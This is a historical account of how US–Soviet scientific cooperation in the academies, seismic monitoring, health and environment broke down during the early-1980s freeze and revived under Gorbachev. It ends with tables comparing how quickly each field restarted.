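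Minutes kept by the National Academy of Sciences (1986) record the two delegations' meeting in Washington from 1 to 3 April 1986, which began on the day the academies signed their new exchange agreement. The agenda covered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, biological weapons, new problems of verification, missile defence and the military balance in Europe. The tone was frank and sometimes funny. Doty compared the remaining dispute over chemical weapons to the last step across a stream, which looked short to the Soviet side and long to the American one, and a colleague had suggested learning to walk on water.

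At that session the biologist Joshua Lederberg said that no forum existed for discussing biological weapons, and that he looked forward to a special subgroup on them. The subgroup met in Moscow six months later, in October 1986, according to a National Academy of Sciences summary (1986). The channel could take on a new subject this quickly because its people, confidentiality rules and meeting routine were already in place.

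### Why the academy changed its mind

By 1984 Frank Press, a geophysicist and the new president of the American academy, was eager to resume the full programme. He planned to send a delegation to the Soviet Union that summer to discuss a new agreement. In early May Sakharov began a hunger strike because the authorities would not let his wife, Yelena Bonner, go abroad for medical treatment. Press told the Soviet Academy on 8 May that talks were impossible in these circumstances.

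The Americans then asked for a sign that Soviet scientists had interceded for the couple. When none came, Press postponed the visit. Aleksandrov cabled back that he had received the message and regretted it, Jan Ziegler of the news agency UPI reported. An academy spokeswoman said nobody expected Soviet scientists to turn their whole government around. The American academy put off its talks only weeks before Reagan announced that the government was ready to revive exchanges.

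The following year, after considerable debate, the council decided to resume a broad programme, although Sakharov was still in Gorky and Bonner was by then confined there with him. Its members had concluded that the council's links with the Soviet Academy were now too weak to offer any hope of getting help for persecuted scientists, and they thought a working channel was worth having even on these terms.

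This reversed the reasoning of 1984, when the academy had asked for help for Sakharov before it would talk. By 1985 its members thought that talks had to come first. The experience of the previous five years supported this view. The freeze had expressed American scientists' anger, but Sakharov's position had worsened while it lasted.

Gorbachev's arrival also made the decision easier, and at Geneva in November 1985 the two governments promised to encourage an agreement between the academies. But Press concluded the agreement without seeking the Reagan administration's approval, though he kept the State Department informed. The Soviet Academy was keen to cooperate as long as the programme dealt with science and not human rights. In this case the main obstacle had been on the American side. Moscow negotiated with the American academy while refusing to discuss space because of SDI.

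### The agreement and the money

The 1986 agreement ran for two years. Its main terms were:

- a meeting of the academies' officers at least once a year
- visits of two to four weeks by up to six academy members from each side
- longer visits by up to 20 scientists a year from each side, within a quota of 50 person-months
- extra visits, outside the quota, for scientists whom the other academy invited
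- up to four workshops in each country over the two years, with about ten participants from each side

The agreement set the same quota for longer visits as in the early 1980s, so it did not immediately restore the larger programme of the 1970s. It allowed eight workshops, down from twelve in a draft negotiated in 1985. The biggest change was that hosts gained more say over whom they received, whereas earlier agreements had relied mainly on each academy to nominate its own travellers. This partly addressed Flory's complaint that Soviet officials sent politically reliable people instead of good scientists.

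The agreement addressed human rights only indirectly, in a short clause on "the environment affecting cooperation" that both academies could accept. The Americans could use the clause to raise the cases of imprisoned scientists, and the Soviet Academy did not have to sign a text that mentioned them. Press also told Congress in 1986 that the academies should discuss human rights every year.

The programme had enough money to start quickly. The National Science Foundation was still providing about $400,000 a year for individual exchanges and related costs. In 1984, during the freeze, the MacArthur Foundation, a large private charity, had also given the academy $3 million for ten years of work with the Soviet Union and China. The academy invested the sum, which it received upfront, and the earnings eventually raised the total to more than $5 million, most of which went to the Soviet programme.

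Spread over ten years, that came to more than $500,000 a year, more than the government contributed. Because the academy already held the money, it did not have to wait for Congress or a federal agency once the council decided to resume. It could also pay for subjects outside the old exchange programme, according to the National Research Council.

### What the workshops achieved

Several activities began within months. In 1986 specialists met in Yalta and drew up a long list of possible energy-saving projects, and the Americans toured power plants, mines and institutes in Siberia for ten days. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident that April, the academy also sponsored visits to assess the damage.

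The scientific workshops took longer to resume because organisers had to find subjects, teams and dates for each one, whereas individual visits had never stopped. The academies chose the first topics in 1986, but the first workshop in the academy's list of evaluations took place in December 1987, twenty months after the agreement. The list contains ten workshops, the same number that the National Research Council counts for the whole period from 1980 to 1991, so apparently none took place between the start of the moratorium and December 1987.

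The academy's staff and the workshop chairs gave the ratings below, which ranged from three stars for the best to two minus signs for the worst.

| Workshop | Date and place | Rating | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of condensed matter | December 1987, Santa Barbara | 3 stars | Outstanding; led to a continuing project |
| Lasers in photochemistry | March 1988, Santa Barbara | 3 stars | Laser research of the highest level |
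| New approaches to vaccines | April 1988, Moscow | 2 minus signs | Opened a dialogue, but the two groups had very different approaches |
| Dense plasmas | May 1988, Santa Fe | 2 stars | Major success; joint work began |
| Earthquake prediction | October 1988, Moscow | 3 stars | Linked seismologists with experts on nonlinear systems |
| Planetary sciences | January 1989, Moscow | 2 stars | Very good meeting, disappointing site visits |
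| High-energy astrophysics | June 1989, Tbilisi | 1 star | Poorly matched teams, but joint work began |
| Plant molecular biology | October 1989, Washington | 2 stars | Good contacts between individual scientists |
| Structure of the genome in complex cells | October 1989, Tbilisi | 2 stars | Very good meeting with too few young Soviet scientists |
| String theory | October–November 1989, Princeton | 3 stars | Very high level |

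The organisers rated their own workshops, so the stars are probably generous, but the differences between ratings are more useful. Soviet researchers were strong in theoretical physics, mathematics and lasers, and three of the four top ratings went to workshops in these fields. A White House comparison in 1985 had placed Soviet molecular biology behind American work, and no biology workshop received the top rating.

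The vaccine meeting failed because the Soviet side left out a large part of its biological research. The Americans were disappointed by the science presented at the workshop and at several institutes they visited afterwards, but they learned the reason only a few years later. The missing research belonged to Biopreparat, a secret complex of institutes and factories that developed biological weapons for the military. Some of its institutes had exactly the skills that the workshop was supposed to discuss.

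The academies' arms-control talks did not reveal Biopreparat either. At the CISAC session of April 1986, a Soviet delegate, Ustinov, told Lederberg that members of the treaty banning biological weapons had been satisfied at their last review with how all countries carried it out. He may not have known about the secret programme. The subgroup on biological weapons held its second meeting in Washington in May 1988, a few weeks after the vaccine workshop, with Lederberg again leading the Americans (National Academy of Sciences, 1988). Scientific contact could build trust among the participants but could not reveal to the Americans what the Soviet government had decided to hide.

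The academies also had mixed results with new subjects outside the natural sciences. They held their first meeting on economic reform in Moscow in 1987, but the Soviet economists mostly still believed in central planning, and both academies had trouble choosing the right participants. The participants were better matched at the next meeting, in the United States, but the discussion was still superficial. Plans for joint work on science education produced little because the discussions kept returning to how the Soviet Union could pay for computers.

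### Sakharov's return and the agreement of 1988

Sakharov returned to Moscow in December 1986, almost nine months after the academies signed their agreement. In a letter about his release, Press reported that Sakharov credited it to "the role of Western academies". His testimony is significant, but it does not settle the argument between boycott and contact, because the American academy had tried both by then and his remark could apply to either. The decision also belonged to Gorbachev, who had his own reasons to win over Soviet intellectuals and Western opinion.

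The Soviet Academy gradually began to answer American questions about particular scientists, although its replies were usually discouraging. Its leaders would intervene only for the Academy's own former employees, who made up less than 10 percent of the scientists on the American lists. They often said that the others could not emigrate because they had once had access to state secrets. By 1988 the Soviet government was letting thousands of people emigrate each year, far more than could have resulted from the academies' appeals.

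That year Press and the new president of the Soviet Academy, Guri Marchuk, held a press conference in Moscow. Marchuk acknowledged that the Soviet human rights record was unsatisfactory and that many scientists had been mistreated. The National Research Council calls him the first Soviet official to say so publicly, and considers this probably the most significant direct result of the American academy's position. The statement is better evidence for the council's 1985 decision than Sakharov's release is, because it came after cooperation had resumed and would have been difficult to arrange without regular meetings between the two presidents.

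If the council had held to its original condition, it would have started negotiating after December 1986. The delay would have been about a year, perhaps less, since a draft already existed. But in 1985 nobody could know that Sakharov would be free so soon, and the agreement gave both academies an active programme when Soviet politics began to change faster.

Press and Marchuk signed a five-year agreement in Moscow on 12 January 1988, three months before the two-year one was due to expire. Jeffrey Mervis reported in *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets* (1988) that the two texts were nearly identical. The quota stayed at 50 person-months at first, but either side could ask for more visits. Soviet officials promised access to laboratories outside the Academy and agreed to a four-week summer workshop for scientists under 30. The workshop was new for a Soviet institution whose members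 averaged about 65 years old.

The political change was still incomplete. Observers warned that the Soviet leaders who wanted closer ties had not yet shown they could win over the rest of the government, according to The Scientist's *Soviets Seek West's Help on AIDS* (1988). Time's *A Travel Permit for Sakharov* (1988) reported that by the autumn Sakharov was a member of the Soviet Academy's governing presidium and had tentative permission to visit the United States.

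### Seismic stations around the test sites

In May 1986, two months after the academies' agreement, the Soviet Academy and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed to monitor each country's main nuclear test site from nearby.

Seismometers can record the waves from an underground nuclear explosion at a great distance, but small explosions are harder to identify because they can resemble earthquakes. A government might also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and American weapons laboratories had long argued that the Soviet Union could cheat on a complete test ban this way. Instruments close to the test site would make cheating much harder, but Moscow had never accepted as much monitoring inside the Soviet Union as Washington wanted.

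Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him, but the Reagan administration refused. The physicist Thomas Cochran of the NRDC then wrote to both leaders, asking them to let private groups set up monitoring stations. The Soviet foreign ministry rejected the idea. Cochran was ready to give up when Jeremy Stone, head of the Federation of American Scientists, suggested approaching the Soviet Academy.

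Stone's organisation already knew whom to ask. In 1980 it had proposed that scientists pledge to boycott official exchanges until Sakharov returned, but when Velikhov invited its leaders to discuss missile defence in 1983, they went to Moscow. In March 1986 Stone brought Cochran to a meeting in Virginia with Soviet scientists, who liked his plan. The next month in Moscow, von Hippel, who had been on the 1983 trip, raised the subject with Velikhov, whose first question was whether he had any good ideas.

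They arranged a workshop in Moscow for May and considered three proposals. One required the United States to join the test moratorium, and another needed support from the US government. The NRDC's proposal required neither, and the NRDC could promise to raise the money itself. The final project used a network design by Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey and a scientific director whom another group had recruited. The NRDC and the Soviet Academy signed the agreement on 28 May.

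Six weeks later, on 9 July, American seismologists set up the first station in Kazakhstan, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1986). The team brought about 20 tons of equipment. Velikhov had told the Americans to come back quickly while the opportunity lasted.

He had not waited for the full Soviet system to approve the project. The CPSU Central Committee's resolution *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) formally endorsed it on the same day the first station went up. The resolution put Velikhov in charge and ordered an interview in Pravda and a television report. The party leadership clearly saw propaganda value in the project, but it also let foreigners place instruments near one of the most secret sites in the country.

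The American half of the project moved much more slowly. The plan called for three stations in each country. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) puts the cost of the first year at $2.4 million, six times the government's annual grant for the academies' exchanges. When Soviet seismologists came to help choose the American sites that November, the administration would not let them visit the sites unless they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the method it preferred for measuring explosions. The Soviet side declined. The NRDC said it could build and run the American stations without the Soviet seismologists.

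Even so, the project had some effect in Washington. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, and the NRDC credited its project with changing the views of important moderates. The measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate just before the Reykjavik summit. Von Hippel thought the project had more political impact than Gorbachev's moratorium because it showed that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own territory. Both judgements come from people involved in the project, but *Советско-американский проект* (2018), by the Russian researchers Amramina and Pilipenko, also credits the work with getting the deadlocked talks on testing moving again.

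No agreement on test monitoring had survived from the 1970s, so this restart depended on people who had met during the freeze rather than on an old text or working group. Von Hippel and Stone had known Velikhov since 1983, and Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who led the Soviet delegation in Virginia, had taken part in the CISAC talks. But these contacts had existed for years without producing a station in Kazakhstan. Gorbachev's moratorium gave the project a purpose, and Velikhov's close relationship with him protected it.

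The US government eventually let Soviet seismologists see the American side of the work. In 1988 Velikhov travelled to Nevada to watch the instruments record a chemical explosion, a counterpart to one the Soviet side had set off for American visitors in Kazakhstan.

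## Health and environment: agreements that stayed in force but were run down

The agreements on health, artificial heart research and the environment stayed in force throughout the freeze, so neither government had to negotiate new ones. Reviving them still took years and meant letting senior officials meet again, finding money for travel and starting new projects as old ones ended. The environmental committee met in 1985 for the first time since December 1979. The next known meeting of the health committee was planned for April 1987, the month the governments signed the new space agreement.

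### How the health agreements worked

*Comrades in Science?*, a Becker Medical Library exhibition at Washington University in St. Louis, traces the health agreement of May 1972 to conversations at a World Health Organization gathering. The agreement first covered cancer, heart disease and environmental health. The US health department and its research arm, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), ran most of the American work. Their Soviet partners were the Ministry of Health and the Academy of Medical Sciences, which was separate from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. A joint committee of senior officials approved the subjects, and by 1980 it had added several more, including arthritis, influenza and eye disease.

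The 1974 artificial heart agreement was a separate umbrella agreement, but the NIH managed it as part of its heart programme and did not count its costs separately. Researchers wanted to build pumps that could assist or replace a failing heart. They needed a power source the patient could carry, controls that adjusted blood flow to the body's needs, and materials that would not damage the blood.

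### Medical research during the freeze

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Carter administration indefinitely postponed the health committee's February 1980 meeting in Washington. The committee had last met in 1978. But the administration let much of the research continue because of its humanitarian purpose. According to a State Department review in the Reagan Library, 62 health projects were active in the first half of 1980, and there were 49 short visits, 30 of them by Soviet specialists.

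The review's summary describes health exchanges as running at "relatively normal levels", but a later passage describes them as substantially lower than before. The details fit the later passage better. Nobody travelled for work on artificial hearts or environmental health in those six months, and two Americans resigned from the arthritis programme for reasons of conscience.

A report to Congress in the same files gives fuller figures for the next two fiscal years. The table combines visits in both directions. Fiscal year 1982 began in October 1981, two months before Poland declared martial law.

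| Subject | Visitor hours, 1981 | Visitor hours, 1982 | US spending, 1981 | US spending, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and artificial heart | 4,248 | 8,016 | $633,000 | $481,000 |
| Influenza and viral hepatitis | 3,432 | 2,640 | $41,000 | $31,000 |
| Cancer | 1,872 | 1,560 | $49,000 | $36,000 |
| Environmental health | 1,128 | 1,296 | $23,000 | $46,000 |
| Arthritis | 408 | 840 | $7,000 | $11,000 |
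| Eye disease | 240 | 240 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Visits by individual specialists | 2,328 | 2,736 | $88,000 | $91,000 |
| Total | 13,656 | 17,328 | $842,000 | $697,000 |

American spending fell by about a sixth between the two years, but visitor hours rose by about a quarter because heart researchers travelled much more. Soviet visitors to the United States accounted for more than three-quarters of the hours. The figures are rough. For example, officials listed no visits longer than 60 days, but they also described a Soviet virologist's six months at an American cancer institute.

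The long studies help explain why heart research held up so well. One compared treatments for severe coronary disease in 1,648 men, about a third of them in the Soviet Union. Doctors in both countries gave one group conventional treatment. American surgeons gave a second group bypass surgery, while Soviet doctors gave their second group intensive drug treatment.

If the conventionally treated groups started with similar symptoms and then did about equally well, the researchers could compare the surgery with the drugs more confidently. They still could not be certain, because patients received one or the other based on their country rather than at random.

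Both sides sent new data to a centre in Seattle twice a year and planned to follow the patients until June 1983. A government could postpone a conference, but a gap in these records would have spoiled years of work. The same was true of a study in which nine American and two Soviet clinics measured fats in the blood. The clinics finished examining their subjects in May 1982, after eight years of collecting data. They found that HDL cholesterol, which is associated with longer life, was higher in the Soviet groups, although both countries had high rates of heart disease.

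Other work needed less travel. Between the start of the agreement and mid-1980, the two countries jointly studied 175 possible cancer drugs, 110 of them Soviet. Seventy-one showed significant activity against tumours. Virologists sent each other new strains of influenza, which did not always appear in both countries at the same time. In 1982 Soviet researchers shared unusual strains that had not yet caused an epidemic.

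In a third kind of project, scientists repeated each other's experiments. Soviet limits on exposure to microwaves were 1,000 times stricter than American ones, and the Americans wanted to know why. Researchers in both countries exposed rats to low levels of microwaves over a long period, and both teams found changes in the animals' blood and behaviour. American researchers had not seen such effects at these levels before.

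Work on artificial hearts also resumed. In August 1981 three Soviet specialists came to the United States to test a Soviet control system, first in the laboratory and then in live animals. A joint symposium followed in Houston in September. The Americans sent materials for artificial hearts to the Soviet Union in return, and the two sides planned further symposia for 1983 and 1985.

But the programme was still shrinking in other ways. Work on mental health had stopped, largely because of reports that Soviet psychiatrists treated dissidents as mentally ill. American officials thought the cancer exchanges and the visits by individual specialists both favoured the Soviet side, and they suspended the visits in 1982. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner, the US government cancelled a visit to the Soviet Union by the NIH's director, James Wyngaarden.

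### The return of senior health officials

In early 1984 State Department officials suggested rescheduling Wyngaarden's visit and, if it went well, sending the health secretary, Margaret Heckler, to Moscow to discuss new work. Health then featured in Reagan's speech that June, in the plans he and Gorbachev endorsed at Geneva, and in the programmes announced in August 1986.

Regular senior-level contact resumed around the same time. The US surgeon general, C. Everett Koop, led a delegation to Moscow and Leningrad in 1986 and met the Soviet health minister, Sergei Burenkov, twice. In a letter to Burenkov that November, Koop (1986) wrote that he wanted more direct contact between scientists and with private American organisations. He expected the NIH's director to visit the Soviet Union that month, about three years after Washington cancelled the earlier trip.

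Koop also looked forward to receiving a Soviet delegation in April 1987 for the health committee's eighth meeting, shortly before the health agreement's term ended on 23 May. If the 1978 meeting was the seventh, the committee had not met for more than eight years. Medical researchers had kept working for much of that time, but the officials who could approve new subjects had not been meeting.

One possible new subject was AIDS. Koop told Burenkov that it threatened public health worldwide, and sent him the AIDS report he had just published for the American public. Koop thought the two countries would gain most from exchanging information on AIDS and on helping people stop smoking.

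### AIDS research and Soviet disinformation

By then the Soviet press was accusing the United States of creating AIDS. In October 1985 the weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* claimed that American scientists had engineered the virus as a biological weapon and that American servicemen, used as test subjects, were spreading it around the world. The story later appeared in major newspapers in more than 50 countries, according to *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (Bailey, 1987), an article by a State Department official. The KGB had been promoting the story since at least July 1983, according to *Disinformation Squared*, a study of the campaign.

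The best-known supporter of the theory was Jacob Segal, an East German biophysicist. He claimed that researchers at Fort Detrick, the US Army's former biological weapons centre in Maryland, had made the virus in the late 1970s by joining a human virus to one that infects sheep. The State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) explains that this was impossible because scientists would first have had to clone both viruses and work out their genetic sequences, and no one cloned either virus until 1983.

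Leading Soviet doctors also rejected the story. When a reporter asked the virologist Viktor Zhdanov, the country's top AIDS expert, whether the United States had developed the virus, he answered, "That is a ridiculous question. Perhaps it was the Martians." Valentin Pokrovsky, the new president of the Academy of Medical Sciences, told a Hungarian magazine in May 1987 that he thought the virus had natural causes. His academy helped run the Soviet side of the health exchanges, so the Americans' partners in medicine were contradicting the Soviet press.

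The campaign grew anyway. In a report dated August 1987, the State Department counted at least 32 appearances of the charge in Soviet print and broadcasting so far that year. Some linked it to the 15th anniversary of the treaty banning biological weapons. The defence ministry's newspaper repeated it in April, and the timber industry's newspaper did in May.

At a meeting on medical and scientific exchanges in the summer of 1987, a senior official of the US Information Agency, which handled American publicity abroad, threatened to suspend cooperation with Moscow on AIDS research, and perhaps in other fields, if the disinformation continued. The Soviet side promised to stop, according to Hi-story Lessons, a website for history teachers.

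Moscow took some time to keep this promise. In August the State Department warned in a cable that the charges were unlikely to disappear soon, although Soviet health officials rejected them and the Politburo, the party's top leadership, had approved more joint research with Western experts. In late October two prominent members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Roald Sagdeev and Vitaly Goldansky, disavowed the charges in the government newspaper Izvestia.

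In early November the State Department's spokesman said the charges had held back proposals for joint work on AIDS, and that the department would keep watching the Soviet press to see whether the campaign had really ended. At the Washington summit in December, Gorbachev was shown evidence that the story was still being used. He replied that he wanted "a new day" without distortion on either side, and the story then faded. In 1988 The Scientist reported that officials from both countries' academies of science and medicine were about to discuss joint work in Moscow, possibly including research on immunity and vaccines.

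The American threat probably helped because Moscow wanted this cooperation. The Soviet Union had its own AIDS patients, and the Politburo's decision gave Soviet doctors a strong argument against a story that damaged their relations with Western colleagues. Philip Handler's warning over Sakharov in 1973 had relied on the same kind of pressure. In 1987, however, much of the cooperation the Americans could withhold was still only proposed, and the spokesman's remarks suggest that they were delaying a new programme more than interrupting an existing one.

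Other pressures make it hard to measure the threat's effect. Scientists in several countries, including a senior doctor in East Berlin, had publicly dismissed Segal's theory. The State Department published its report on Soviet disinformation in October, the month of the Izvestia article, and both governments were preparing for a summit. The delay also did harm, since doctors in both countries were trying to understand the same new epidemic.

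### The environmental agreement and its eleven areas

The 1972 environmental agreement covered a much wider range of work, with projects in each of eleven areas. The next table gives the number of projects in early 1980, when officials counted 42, although only about a third were running. The last column is based on the American government's assessment of the work in fiscal years 1981 and 1982. The documents containing the count and the assessment are both in the Reagan Library.

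| Area | Subject | Projects, 1980 | American assessment, 1981–82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Air pollution | 7 | Balanced benefits |
| II | Water pollution | 4 | Balanced benefits |
| III | Pollution from farming | 4 | Balanced in some projects |
| IV | Cities | 5 | – |
| V | Nature conservation | 8 | Large US gains; almost unaffected by cuts |
| VI | Pollution of the sea | 2 | – |
| VII | Biological and genetic effects of pollution | 2 | – |
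| VIII | Climate | 3 | Large US gains; fewer Soviet visits in 1982 |
| IX | Earthquake prediction | 5 | Large US gains; fewer Soviet visits in 1982 |
| X | Arctic ecosystems | 0 | Work done under other areas |
| XI | Environmental law and administration | 2 | Soviet side postponed two visits |

American scientists often brought better instruments and analytical methods, while the Soviet side provided unusual data, access to remote regions and fully equipped expeditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which coordinated the American work, expected one project on freshwater pollution to yield research worth at least $600,000 for about $15,000 in travel. This estimate was probably optimistic, because the agency wanted the programme to continue and made the estimate before the research was complete.

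The environmental committee held its eighth meeting in December 1979, a few weeks before American officials banned high-level contacts, and had already approved a full programme for 1980. The ban therefore did little immediate damage to planning, but the administration still cut exchanges sharply, to 52 specialists in the first half of 1980 from 139 a year earlier.

Soviet secrecy could hinder even close partners. The two countries had exchanged seismographs to improve tsunami warnings, and the Soviet instrument in Hawaii had been sending data for some time. The American instrument on Sakhalin, in the Soviet Far East, produced no useful data. Soviet officials said it was not working properly but would not let an American technician repair it. In 1980 the American project leader insisted that both countries take their instruments home.

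### Why cooperation declined after 1981

In November 1981, a month before martial law in Poland, the administration decided to extend the environmental agreement, as the EPA and other agencies had recommended. The timing may have helped, because a few weeks later officials were looking for ways to punish Moscow. But Washington also extended the health agreements, so the subject of an agreement probably mattered at least as much as the date of the decision.

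The extension kept the agreement in force but provided no money for work under it. US government spending on the agreement fell from $277,000 in fiscal 1981 to $195,500 in 1982, and the hours American officials spent on it fell by about a third. The number of Soviet visitors to the United States dropped from 69 to 37.

Both governments contributed to the decline. Soviet officials repeatedly complained that they could not easily fund exchanges while the joint committee was not meeting. Travel became harder when Washington suspended flights by the Soviet airline Aeroflot in response to events in Poland. American agencies had no separate budget for work with the Soviet Union, so ordinary budget cuts affected it too. American officials expected this problem to continue whatever happened in foreign policy.

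The ban on high-level contacts also prevented the appointment of a new American co-chairman for the committee. By early 1984 the EPA was having serious trouble coordinating even routine business. State Department officials suggested filling the post with William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, or Ray Arnett, an assistant secretary of the interior. They also wanted to invite the Soviet co-chairman, Yuri Izrael, who had the rank of minister, and to accept a standing Soviet invitation to a committee meeting.

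Some work under the environmental agreement continued even when relations were at their worst. In August 1983, three young Siberian tigers went from Moscow zoos to the United States. In November and December, about two months after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner, scientists from both countries sailed across the Pacific on a Soviet research ship to study pollutants that travel long distances.

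Reagan offered to revive the environmental agreement in a June 1984 speech, and political conditions allowed the joint committee to meet again in 1985. Neither government had to change the 1972 text, which also covered the consultations that the two leaders planned at Geneva in November 1985.

### Working Group VIII on climate

Area VIII, usually known as Working Group VIII, studied how environmental change affected the climate. One of its three projects examined changes in the atmosphere's heat balance and included work on climates of the distant past. Another dealt with carbon dioxide, ozone and fine particles in the air. The third looked at whether changes in the Sun's activity affected weather and climate.

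The group kept meeting during the freeze, though the 1982 cut in Soviet visits affected it. In early 1985 it discussed satellite data on clouds and hurricanes, almost three years after the space agreement had lapsed and the working group on weather satellites had ended with it. Climate scientists could take up part of that working group's subject because it also concerned the environment, and they already had an agreement and a group to discuss it in.

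This was a useful but limited way around the lapse. The climate group could compare measurements and methods, but it could not plan a new satellite or replace the engineers from the old space groups. Researchers also needed data that one of the governments already had and was willing to share.

Anisimov, Orttung and colleagues (2024), in *Cold War Legacy of Science Cooperation Offers Hope Today*, describe the group as a mix of leading experts and early-career scientists. They credit its members with explaining climate change to senior policymakers well before the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was set up in 1988. They present the agreement as a model for present-day Arctic research, so they have a reason to emphasise its success.

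### The specialists who kept it going

*A Common Language of the Earth* (Amramina, 2021), a history dissertation on American and Soviet earth scientists, gives the most detailed explanation of why the environmental programme survived. Amramina argues that the programme was productive mainly because of the energy and commitment of mid-level specialists. They worked together in the field and the laboratory, learned each other's languages and exchanged Christmas cards. They also defended their joint work when officials wanted less of it.

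Amramina interviewed 23 American and 11 Russian participants and used archives in both countries. Her interviews are probably somewhat rosy, especially about the American side, because people who enjoyed the work were more likely to talk about it. Several Russians avoided her questions or sent her to a colleague. For Soviet scientists, joint work could also mean difficult paperwork, careful dealings with the security services and the strain of speaking English.

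The State Department's review of early 1980 supports her argument. In it, officials reporting on the environmental agreement credited "close working relations between project leaders" with keeping the framework intact. They wrote this within months of the first cuts, too early for nostalgia to have shaped their account. American heart researchers gave a similar explanation two years later, saying that relationships built up over years had remained open despite political tension.

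Specialists at this level had an advantage over ministers and ambassadors because they usually needed each other's data whatever their governments were doing, and they attracted less attention. When a senior post was vacant, as the American co-chairmanship was for a time, project leaders could still write letters, exchange samples and finish papers. Much of the environmental research continued by correspondence after January 1980.

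Some American doctors left the health programme in 1980 over Afghanistan or the treatment of Soviet dissidents, while others stayed because they thought humanitarian work was especially important in bad times. Those who stayed could not approve their own travel or pay for new projects. By 1982 American officials reported that some of the most active environmental projects were languishing, even though the scientists involved still valued them.

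### Whether a surviving agreement made the restart faster

The clearest comparison is between the environmental agreement, which stayed in force, and the agreements on transportation, energy and basic science, which lapsed. Moscow had not tied any of these subjects to SDI, as it had space. The environmental committee met in 1985, but the three lapsed agreements were still waiting for preliminary meetings in late October 1986. With an agreement still in force, officials did not have to negotiate a new text and could convene an existing committee.

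Health supports the same conclusion less strongly. Senior officials returned slowly, and the committee's meeting was planned for April 1987, no earlier than the new space agreement. But medical researchers had kept working for much of the freeze, while the space working groups had stopped meeting when their agreement lapsed.

The difference came from Washington's choice of agreements as well as from the legal texts. Washington had kept the agreements it considered humanitarian, useful and fairly safe. American intelligence analysts reviewing the exchanges of early 1980 found that American doctors benefited from Soviet clinical data, and the health exchanges also provided useful intelligence. The analysts were much more worried about advanced computers, metals and instruments. Health and environmental work would therefore probably have been easier to restart than energy or transportation work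 even if all the agreements had lapsed.

A surviving agreement also let the two governments resume work with less publicity. They could schedule a visit or committee meeting without announcing a new treaty, which gave opponents fewer occasions to object. This helped while relations were still poor, but it did not necessarily bring funding.

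## What the cases show about speed

The two governments went almost five years without a space agreement, while American seismologists set up their first station in Kazakhstan about four months after Soviet scientists took an interest in the plan. These figures are hard to compare because they cover several kinds of delay: the time it took for each side to become willing to negotiate, for the two to agree on terms, and for work to start.

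In the table, a side counts as ready once it had made or accepted an offer to negotiate, or had recorded a decision to negotiate. Signing an agreement does not count as evidence of readiness, because political will would then explain every agreement by definition. The last two columns count months from when both sides were ready.

| Cooperation | Break | What survived | US side ready | Soviet side ready | Signed | First joint work | Months to signing | Months to work |
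|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exchanges | End of 1979 | Old agreements and drafts | June 1984 | By September 1984 | November 1985 | Had continued case by case | 14 | – |
| Academies | February 1980 | Individual visits, CISAC, private money | 1985 | By 1984 | April 1986 | Energy meeting, 1986 | 3–15 | Under 24 |
| Space | May 1982 | NASA–Academy arrangement, flights, data | July 1985 | August 1986 | April 1987 | Working group, August 1987 | 8 | 12 |
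| Transportation | September 1983 | Renewal almost ready to sign | October 1986 | October 1986 | By June 1988 | – | 19 | – |
| Basic science | July 1982 | Standards memorandum, some physics | October 1986 | October 1986 | January 1989 | Joint proposals from May 1989 | 27 | 31 |
| Environment | Run down from January 1980 | Agreement, projects | June 1984 | By early 1984 | Not needed | Committee, 1985 | – | 6–18 |
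| Health | Run down from January 1980 | Agreement, long studies | June 1984 | By November 1985 | Not needed | Committee due April 1987 | – | 17 |
| Fusion | Never fully stopped | Bilateral programme, Vienna studies | November 1985 | November 1985 | – | Joint design, 1988 | – | 25–37 |
| Seismic stations | No earlier programme | Personal contacts | March 1986 | March 1986 | May 1986 | July 1986 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

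The table gives a range where only the year is certain. For health, the date marks when official planning resumed, since medical researchers had never stopped working.

### What political will explains

Space and basic science are the best pair to compare, because their agreements lapsed within two months of each other over the same crisis in Poland. This table divides each field's delay into stages, in months.

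| Stage | Space | Basic science |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse until both governments were ready | 51 | 51 |
| Ready until signing | 8 | 27 |
| Signing until the first joint group met | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 63 | 93 |

Political unwillingness accounts for about four-fifths of the delay in space and a little over half of the delay in basic science. The cooperation that survived did little to shorten this period of unwillingness. The biosatellite flights, the sharing of Venus data and the NASA–Academy arrangement continued from 1982 to 1985 without leading to a new agreement.

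Yuri Andropov was willing to restore cooperation before Gorbachev took power. In the summer of 1983, Moscow accepted talks on general exchanges, and the two governments were about to renew the transportation agreement and discuss maritime search and rescue. All three plans stopped after the loss of the Korean airliner that September. The rescue talks did not open until January 1985, according to State Department papers of January 1986 in the Reagan Library.

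The opening of 1983 lasted less than three months. Of the revivals in the first table, only the seismic agreement clearly moved fast enough to be signed in that time. A slow restart is therefore risky, because it leaves more time for another crisis to stop it.

The seismic project is also a more direct test of political will, because the same people and the same private money were behind both the Soviet and American halves. Work began within weeks in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet leadership approved, but Soviet seismologists had to wait until 1988 to watch the instruments in the United States, where the administration was unwilling.

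Fusion is weaker evidence than it first appears, because researchers could build on existing programmes and still did not begin the joint design until 1988.

Approval from the top did not always produce quick results either. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed a work plan that gave officials until 20 October to agree on dates for preliminary talks in several fields. The talks on basic science took place almost a year later.

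### What the remnants explain

Surviving agreements let some work restart while relations were still poor, as when the environmental committee met in 1985.

However, once both sides were ready, fields with a surviving agreement were not clearly faster to resume. The environmental committee took between 6 and 18 months to meet, and the health committee was due to meet after about 17 months. In space, where the agreement had lapsed, the first working group met after 12 months.

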